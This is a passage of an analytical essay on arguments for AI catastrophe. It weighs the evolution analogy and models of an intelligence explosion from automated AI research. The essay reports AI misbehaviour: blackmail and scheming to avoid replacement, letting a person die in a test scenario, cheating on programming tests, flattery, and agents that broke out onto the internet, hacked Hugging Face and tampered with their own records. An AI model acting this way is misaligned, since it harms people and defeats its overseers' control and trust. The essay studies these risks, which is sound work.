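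Collier had seemed to say that the argument fails without a jump, but in this correction she says that it supports less confidence without one. One of the book's defenders in the same discussion agreed that the argument doesn't show that catastrophe is certain.

Harms still thinks there is only one try, however gradual the progress. He compares it to an asteroid that people can try to deflect only once. They may know a lot about spacecraft, but if they miss, nobody will be left to try again. He thinks work on weaker AIs is useful practice, but not a try at the real problem. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between an AI that can't resist people and one that can defeat them all. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which couldn't conquer the world either. AIs with that much power, they argue, would give people a chance to find and fix faults.

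Gradual progress greatly reduces the risk from AI only if people notice early failures and learn something from them that still holds for the next system. Suppose, for illustration, that a method of aligning AI has a 50 per cent chance of failing if developers jump straight to a superintelligence, but a 5 per cent chance of failing at each step if they get there in ten smaller ones. If any failure would be fatal, the total risk is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, only a little better than jumping. If they can survive and repair any failure before the last step, the risk is 5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that slow progress could end in disaster. To be nearly certain that it will, they need to show that the lessons won't carry over, and a jump is the most obvious reason why they wouldn't.

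### Breeders know what they are breeding for

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution is not a person and never had a goal that humans could fail to share. This objection doesn't defeat the argument, because the post also gives a version that doesn't require evolution to have a goal. In that version, evolution is treated as the measure of error in a training run. Humans don't want to minimise that error, so an AI may not want to minimise the error that its developers train it to reduce.

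A more serious problem is that developers can choose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training a model for a task to breeding animals. Breeders look at the animals, decide which qualities they like and change their methods if they don't like the results. Christiano had made this objection in 2022. He thought that if people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the descendants would probably have those qualities at every level of ability humans now reach. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might not break down until far beyond that level.

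In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich develop a related idea while arguing against the claim that competition between AIs will make them selfish. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks cases of natural selection by how closely they resemble the standard biological one. They count computer viruses as a marginal case, because the most infectious ones survive but they often don't mutate. They place AI development closer to domestication, since people select AIs for qualities such as obedience. This is a good reason not to expect AIs to have the selfish drives of wild animals. It is less reassuring about proxies, because a breeder who selects for friendly behaviour may get an animal that has learned to behave well only when the breeder is nearby.

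A thought experiment by Byrnes shows why choosing the rewards may not be enough. He does not find the comparison with evolution useful either, so he replaces evolution with an intelligent designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them brains that learn throughout life and sensible rewards, such as pleasure from sweet food. Her humans still end up with ice cream and contraception. Although Ev had foresight and picked every reward herself, she rewarded things that only usually led to what she wanted. But Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas a developer who sees an AI doing the equivalent of inventing contraception can change the rewards and train it again.

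MacAskill, who co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, emphasised this difference in his review of the book. Developers can test an AI in a wide variety of situations before giving it any power, whereas natural selection could not act on how our ancestors would behave in a supermarket. A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI accepted that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, but doubted that these tools would be enough if companies raced to build superintelligence. It is especially hard to test how an AI would behave if it could overpower people. An AI that can't may behave well because misbehaving would fail, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could succeed.

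MacAskill replied that if present methods are insufficient rather than useless, it is hard to be sure they will stay insufficient, especially once AIs are helping with the research. He put the risk of an AI takeover at between 1 and 10 per cent. He also expects AI to speed up AI research enormously, and calls that the key challenge. So he rejects the book's use of evolution but still fears an intelligence explosion.

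### The genome is small

Barnett and colleagues' main objection is that natural selection could shape human motives only through the genome. The genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much, and gradient descent can adjust each number directly.

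Like Pope, Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is more like a person's learning within one lifetime than like evolution. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* also argues for that comparison. Barnett and colleagues say "You do get what you train for" when people raise a child in a society where everyone considers it immoral to charge interest on loans, because the child will very probably grow up to agree.

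Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference between genomes and networks, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* they argue that it makes matters worse. Our ancestors did better if others saw them as loyal friends. The genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make many of them care about their friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could produce an AI that always says what a friend would say without feeling anything like friendship, just as a network can learn to predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

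*Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar argument about empathy. Early humans needed to guess what other humans were thinking. Each already had a brain much like everyone else's, so the easiest method was to imagine being the other person. That may be why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. An AI has no human brain to start from and has to build its model of people from scratch, so it has no reason to acquire sympathy. *Human Values Are Contingent* also argues that developers probably couldn't raise an AI like a child, because the effects of an upbringing depend on the kind of brain that receives it, and an AI doesn't have a human one.

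This answers the example about interest well. The example shows that human brains readily absorb the morals around them, but also that a person can learn a moral rule and miss its purpose. Medieval merchants who accepted the ban on interest found many ways to charge for loans under other names.

But this answer creates a problem for the book. If the small genome explains why humans are kind, and that reason doesn't apply to AI, then the small genome may also explain why humans don't pursue reproduction, and that reason wouldn't apply to AI either. We can't learn from evolution which of the two effects is larger. Yudkowsky and Soares do have a consistent view, that any blind search keeps whatever works first, which depends on the details. But the more the details matter, the less we can predict from a single case. In one part of the supplement they compare developers to natural selection,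 and in another they warn against general biological analogies because gradient descent is so different.

### Possible and probable

Matthew Barnett had already complained about arguing by analogy. He collected examples of people worried about AI comparing it to aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. The comparison shows that an AI could turn on the people who raised it, but it gives no reason to think that an AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

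Barnett likewise thought the comparison with evolution was a fair way to show that a training process can produce a mind with goals other than those it was trained for. To show that this is likely, he thought, someone would have to explain why evolution is a better comparison than learning within a lifetime, which might suggest a different conclusion. He wanted people to argue from detailed models of AI instead. One reader objected that Barnett had no such model either. Barnett had described his expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and the reader thought that deciding what counts as straightforward was also reasoning by analogy, "with extra steps". The objection is partly right, although anyone who extrapolates from AI systems can at least check the forecast against the next few.

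The MIRI colleague who answered MacAskill says that evolution helped researchers notice that the link between what a process rewards and what the resulting mind wants is complicated and depends on accidents. Researchers could then examine that link without referring to evolution. This isn't quite the argument Barnett criticised, that evolution failed to give humans the right goals and so developers will fail too. The colleague added that someone could have worked out the point about rewards from first principles, and that the book's main case doesn't rest on the analogy.

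The colleague also made the argument without evolution. Selecting a mind for success tends to give it many different drives that happen to balance in a way that succeeds in training. AI systems already show signs of such drives, some of them very odd. When developers fix a problem, they usually suppress the behaviour without finding its cause, so the drives remain. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. They call the squirrel only one example of how things could go wrong, and they expect trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, even one that resembles nothing in biology.

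So these two opponents agree on more than they seem to. Barnett accepts evolution as an illustration of what is possible, and the MIRI colleague says it was mainly an aid to noticing a possibility. If that is all it is, the argument needs other evidence that the possibility is likely. The claim that selection tends to fill minds with many drives isn't enough by itself, because evolution is still the best-known example of it. A reader who believes the claim because of squirrels and ice cream is still relying on evolution, as was the expert with the hunch about chimpanzees in the first section.

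### Flattery, cheating and other evidence from AI

Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, wanted evidence about AI, and some was available by 2025. Barnett and colleagues list six examples that Yudkowsky and Soares give online.

| Behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite | AI system |
|---|---|
| Blackmail, scheming and leaving messages for itself | Claude Opus 4 |
| Choosing to let a person die to avoid replacement, in an invented scenario | Several models |
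| Regular cheating on programming tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Antisemitic outbursts under the name "MechaHitler" | Grok |
| Extreme flattery after an update | ChatGPT |
| Encouraging users' delusions | Several chatbots |

Yudkowsky and Soares think the list of AI misbehaviour fits their view that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues think it fits human drives better, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They have a point about the word "alien", because models learn from human writing and much of their bad behaviour looks like imitation. But the goals argument requires only that an AI want something its developers didn't intend. That could be something humans have wanted too, and a superintelligence with Hitler's values would still be dangerous.

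The examples also differ in what went wrong. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, but people came to want other things. If developers reward a model when its program passes a set of automatic tests, and the model deletes the tests or writes special code to get around them, it has done exactly what they rewarded, and their mistake was rewarding the wrong thing. Yudkowsky's older statement of the goals argument, which *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* quotes, is about the harder case in which developers reward exactly the right thing and the AI still doesn't adopt it as a goal. Cheating on tests is therefore good evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but weaker evidence for the claim that human evolution illustrates.

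The cheating has been hard to eliminate. In the discussion under Harms's post, one programmer reported that newer versions of Claude cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that half an hour of work still usually included several cases where a model ignored clear instructions in order to get a result that passed on a technicality.

The book itself offers a closer match to the human case. In late 2022, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around this training by asking in Portuguese. The companies wanted the models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models had learned something narrower that looked the same in training. Similarly, humans evolved to like sweetness rather than nutrition itself, though the chatbot example is smaller in scale and doesn't clearly involve a goal. Barnett and colleagues add that people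 find many such failures by searching for inputs that will break the system, and they see no reason to think that a superintelligence would mostly encounter such inputs.

The supplement offers flattery as a drive that training on human approval created, which should make it the clearest case, but a MIRI researcher who had spent months studying flattery cautioned in the same discussion that nobody knows its cause. If models flatter because human approval rewards it, more training on approval should produce more flattery. In experiments that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023, one method of optimising for approval increased only one of three kinds of flattery, and another increased two. The models also flattered users a good deal before the second kind of training began. The researcher thought these results were too mixed to support a confident explanation. That warning applies equally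 to Yudkowsky and Soares and to critics who call the motive perfectly human.

Good behaviour in models is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office. The biscuits could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but the idea is absurd without some specific sign of it. The comparison is unfair in one way, because we know a lot about why people share food, and nobody adjusted the coworker's brain to make them act friendly. If training would make an AI act friendly whatever its goals were, then friendly behaviour is about equally likely whether its goals are good or bad, and should barely change our estimate of which they are.

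But Barnett and colleagues' wider complaint, that the theory can explain anything, is harder to answer. If blackmail and cheating count as evidence for the theory, a lasting decline in them, in new situations and in much more capable models, must count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that the decline is weaker evidence than the original misbehaviour, because developers were trying to hide the symptoms, but not that it is no evidence at all. Barnett and colleagues see such a decline from GPT-1 to GPT-5, as OpenAI released models, found problems and corrected them.

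### The book with evolution taken out

The book's claim about capability hardly depends on the comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares need AI to surpass people eventually, and they can support that with the speed of recent progress and the lack of any reason for it to stop at the human level. They use the comparison with chimpanzees to argue for a sudden threshold. Without it, they can still argue that AI improving AI could produce a threshold, but they lose the only example of a general mind that seems to have crossed one. That weakens the case for a sudden takeoff. They say this wouldn't affect their conclusion that superintelligence would kill everyone.

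Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about goals loses more without the analogy with evolution. They can still point out that very different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, that companies have already trained models to do things they didn't want, and that nobody can safely test what an AI would do if it were able to take over. Those are good reasons to take the danger seriously, but human evolution is our only example of a mind that became able to remake its surroundings and then used that ability to pursue something other than what its training had favoured.

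One example can't support near-certainty either. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases when we know nothing else, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials. One success in one trial gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent, before any reduction for the differences between genomes and networks. Squirrels and beavers don't add independent cases, because the same process produced them. The evolutionary argument can therefore move a reader from doubt to serious worry about an AI's goals, but the confidence expressed in the book's title has to rest mostly on other grounds.

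Some of it comes from a claim that doesn't depend on evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with unintended goals wouldn't leave people alone, because a world full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to achieve most goals. This resembles Bostrom's argument that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources. Even a modest probability of unintended goals would alarm a reader who accepts their claim, and the evidence from AI systems may be enough to establish that probability without the analogy with evolution.

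## The argument from automated AI research

Most current attempts to model an intelligence explosion start from AI research. Once AI systems can do all the work of improving AI, better software would supply more research labour, and the extra labour would improve the software further. This is close to Good's argument, but the loop can begin with machines that merely match human researchers.

"Software" here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and training methods. Modellers concentrate on it because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chip factories take years, as Chan and colleagues point out. They estimate that one leading company's current computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

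### The growth equation

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and R for the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

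While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in step with A, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much labour. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. (This r is not the exponent in the first section's equation, although 1 is the threshold for both.)

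Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ).

| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | After ten doublings, the next one takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% as long as the last | Half as long as the first |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 107% as long as the last | Twice as long as the first |

In the top row, if the first doubling takes a month, infinitely many doublings happen within about fifteen months. In the bottom row, progress continues but keeps slowing down. A small change in two numbers turns an explosion into a slowdown, much as a small change in k does in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. Unlike k, r is something researchers can try to measure.

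### Measuring r

They estimate r from records of human research. If software improved and the research workforce grew, both at steady rates, the extra labour must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. The equation then makes r equal to the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of the research workforce. In other words, r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. By this method, the Moore's law figures that Thorstad cites give an r of nearly 5 for chips.

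Epoch AI's best data was on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how many tests they run and how much each change improves its play. For other fields, it had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing papers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill later estimated r for three fields of AI from the number of papers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate what r will be for AI software as a whole once AI has taken over the research.

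| Estimate | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The whole US economy | About 0.25 |
| Epoch AI | Stockfish | 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 |
| Epoch AI | Computer vision | About 1.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software after full automation | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |

Most estimates of r for AI are above 1, but their ranges usually include values below 1. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now depend on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including more of it would raise the estimate of r.

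Davidson and Houlden use a lot of judgement to reach a single figure. They begin with the estimate for computer vision and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
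| Researchers would have no new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Researchers will already have found many of the easier improvements | 1.2 |

Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress will accelerate after full automation.

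### How fast the loop would run

Even if r is above 1, progress could be slow if the loop starts slowly. Davidson and Houlden imagine that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expect it to make software progress only about 8 times as fast, and possibly as little as 2 or as much as 32 times. They also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits.

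They conclude that there is about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. This is an intelligence explosion by most definitions, though far milder than the one Yudkowsky described in 2008.

If every input in their equations takes its middle value, nearly all the extra speed in this forecast comes from replacing people with a much larger and faster workforce, and very little from the loop of AI improving itself. In that case, r falls below 1 after eight doublings of software, which take just under three months, and progress peaks at only about 16 per cent faster than it was immediately after the eightfold boost. The more dramatic outcomes need a higher r or more distant limits. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else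 got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half.

### Whether computing power would hold it back

The simple equation treats research as only thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and experiments use chips. A million AI researchers sharing one company's chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, more labour is useless without more computing power, and vice versa. If σ is 1 or higher, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power.

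*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the first estimates of how easily labour can replace computing power (σ) at leading AI companies. In the basic model, labour replaces computing power easily. But in a second model, which accounts for the growing computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the leading systems, σ is about 0 and an explosion based on software alone looks impossible.

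So it matters a great deal whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that automated researchers might get better at this. Researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by only 40 per cent.

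*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an intermediate σ of about 0.83, at which labour can replace computing power fairly well but not without limit. Even an endless supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times as fast. (If labour and computing power matter equally at the start, the exact limit is 2⁵, or 32.) This limit rules out endless acceleration, but it would still allow thirty years of software progress in one year, which could be very dangerous.

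A more damaging calculation by Ho and Whitfill starts from their estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on computing power and a third on people. If σ equals 1, extra labour then counts for only a third as much as the simple equation assumes, so r must be divided by three, which puts all their estimates of r below 1. Chan and colleagues quote the range from before this adjustment, 1.2 to 1.9, and discuss computing power separately, so we shouldn't read that range as a forecast for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

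Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller cut for the same problem, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the leading training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so past progress happened without companies becoming able to run more of these experiments. This argument is reasonable, but their final estimate depends heavily on it. If they had divided by three at that step, the estimate would have been about 0.5.

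Better statistics on past research probably won't settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Only a few companies could afford to run such tests at the largest scale.

Even if better software is not enough to sustain an acceleration in AI progress, AI could also improve the chips. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put the chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration at about 50 per cent. Their estimate rises to about 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90 per cent if robots also build them. These figures ignore regulation and deliberate decisions to slow down. Designing and manufacturing chips takes longer than changing software, so an explosion that depended on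 better chips would probably give people more warning.

### More researchers or better ones

The simple equation also assumes that one researcher of twice the ability is equivalent to two ordinary ones. If so, a large enough crowd of first-year students could do better research than the scientist who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and distinguishes greater efficiency, which lets the same chips do more work on tasks AI has already mastered, from greater capability, which lets AI do a larger share of research tasks.

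An intelligence explosion requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. Improving only capability means the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing time. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and the smaller of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

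Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Running the model many times with values drawn from the uncertain inputs produced an explosion in 49 per cent of cases. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

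Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The 49 per cent figure is therefore closer to the chance of an explosion if that need doesn't slow research, and anyone who expects it to has reason to use a lower figure.

### What AI can do in the laboratories now

All of this assumes that AI will be able to do AI research, and the evidence for that has become much stronger. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that publicly available models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, now double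 about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are also improving on work that is hard to score.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, had already found that pace, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures don't yet show a slowdown.

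The acceleration is real, but it doesn't show that r is above 1. AI companies were also buying far more chips and hiring more people, and either could have raised the pace without help from AI. The improvement may also be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. In Tadepalli's model, faster growth in time horizons would raise the returns to capability but would not directly change the returns to efficiency, which are already lower.

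The companies' own figures show that AI is quickly taking over their research and development. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent by May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all of this work. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

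How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work is left for people. If AI did 26 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 80 per cent it would go five times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Because automating the last few tasks adds far more speed than automating the first few, steady automation could have small effects for years and then large ones. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion but are probably getting close.

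Some critics consider the lack of an explosion so far to be strong evidence against one. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody has seen sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that progress has followed smooth curves, with no sign of acceleration, while becoming more expensive. Spending on research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year between 2020 and 2025, while annual gains on a well-known test of knowledge fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The test is a poor measure of progress because its scores can't exceed 100 per cent and the leading models were already close to that. The claim that progress isn't accelerating is also out of date, given later results from METR and Epoch AI. No explosion has occurred, as El Louadi says, but the modellers expect one only after AI has taken over most of the research, so its absence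 before then is weak evidence about r.

### Where evolution still appears

El Louadi attributes the case for catastrophe to a chain of claims from Good and Bostrom, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. The chain doesn't include human evolution, and the modellers' arguments don't need it either. Davidson and Houlden contrast their own evidence, which comes from recent machine learning, with the mixture of chess, economic growth and human evolution in Yudkowsky's 2013 paper. Davidson and colleagues use the growth of the human population as a historical precedent. The population took about 1,100 years to double from the year 0, but only 40 years to double from 1960. Larger populations had more people to invent better ways of growing food, so this precedent, like Hanson's, concerns culture and technology.

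Evolution plays a minor part in Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far software can improve. They calculate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations and guess that the first AI able to replace all AI researchers will take 10²⁸ to train. Software could therefore become about ten thousand times more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. They expect that much more improvement is possible beyond that, partly because natural selection is blind and often produces clumsy designs. In giraffes, for example, one nerve runs down the neck and back up to end near where it started.

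This estimate mostly affects how long an explosion could last. It also slightly affects r, because the last of Davidson and Houlden's adjustments depends on how close the limits are. But the comparison with human learning requires only that we can measure what a brain does, whatever process produced it. Without the remark about natural selection, they could still point to the brain's slow signals and a person's limited time for study as reasons to think machines could learn more efficiently.

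Researchers have also used evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to create advanced AI. In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of life had performed about 10⁴¹ calculations, ten trillion times the figure of 10²⁸ above. Cotra treated this as one of several estimates of what developers might need and gave it a tenth of the total weight. The estimate can affect a forecast of when AI will match people, but it doesn't help predict what happens after that.

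Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more recent comparison in a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. He argued that developers would run out of internet text for training ever larger models and have to find something else to scale up. He showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic scales. Most mammals lie along one line, but our hominid relatives lie along a steeper one, which he took as a biological example of a new way to scale. The comparison is encouraging for someone looking for a new method, but it provides no estimate of r, because the slope shows how brain size varies with body size, not how much intelligence a given amount of research yields.

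AI researchers can also assess the explosion argument without hearing about evolution. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked people who had published at leading conferences how likely a version of the argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The question didn't mention apes, brains or natural selection. Most respondents gave the argument at least about an even chance. Some may have had human evolution in mind anyway, but they didn't need it to understand the argument.

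The argument from automated research is about the pace of progress, so it doesn't show what AI will want. Chan and colleagues base that part of their case on the behaviour of recent systems. In one incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on tests of their hacking skills. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident shows that AI can act well outside the limits its developers set. Like the examples of cheating in the last section, it doesn't show whether the agents had goals of their own or were pursuing their assigned task recklessly. Chan and colleagues add that automation makes the problem worse, since people who no longer do the research may lose the skill to check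 it, and a misaligned AI could corrupt the systems it helps to build. None of these concerns depends on the analogy with human evolution.

### Whether the argument could have stood alone earlier

If we remove evolution from the argument today, almost nothing changes. The remaining evidence supports roughly even odds of an explosion driven by software alone, or lower odds for someone persuaded by Ho and Whitfill's calculation about computing power. Evolution can't raise those odds much. It might suggest that minds kept improving up to the human level without requiring unreasonable resources, but the open questions are about experiments, chips and abilities beyond that level.

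In 2008 the argument would have been much weaker on its own. No AI system could do useful AI research, and nobody had good evidence about when one would. Nobody could have measured r for modern machine learning either, since the computer vision data that Davidson and Houlden start from begin in 2012. Someone could still have written down the condition that r must exceed 1, because Jones's equation dates from 1995 and Good's idea is older.

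A modeller in 2013 would have had to borrow a value of r from another field. Estimates of r are about 0.3 for the US economy and about 5 for computer chips, so the choice of field would have decided the answer. Yudkowsky had some evidence from chess programs, but not the detailed records that Epoch AI later used. The argument could have shown that an explosion was possible and what it would depend on, but it would not have given much reason to expect one. This helps explain why Yudkowsky relied so heavily on human evolution.
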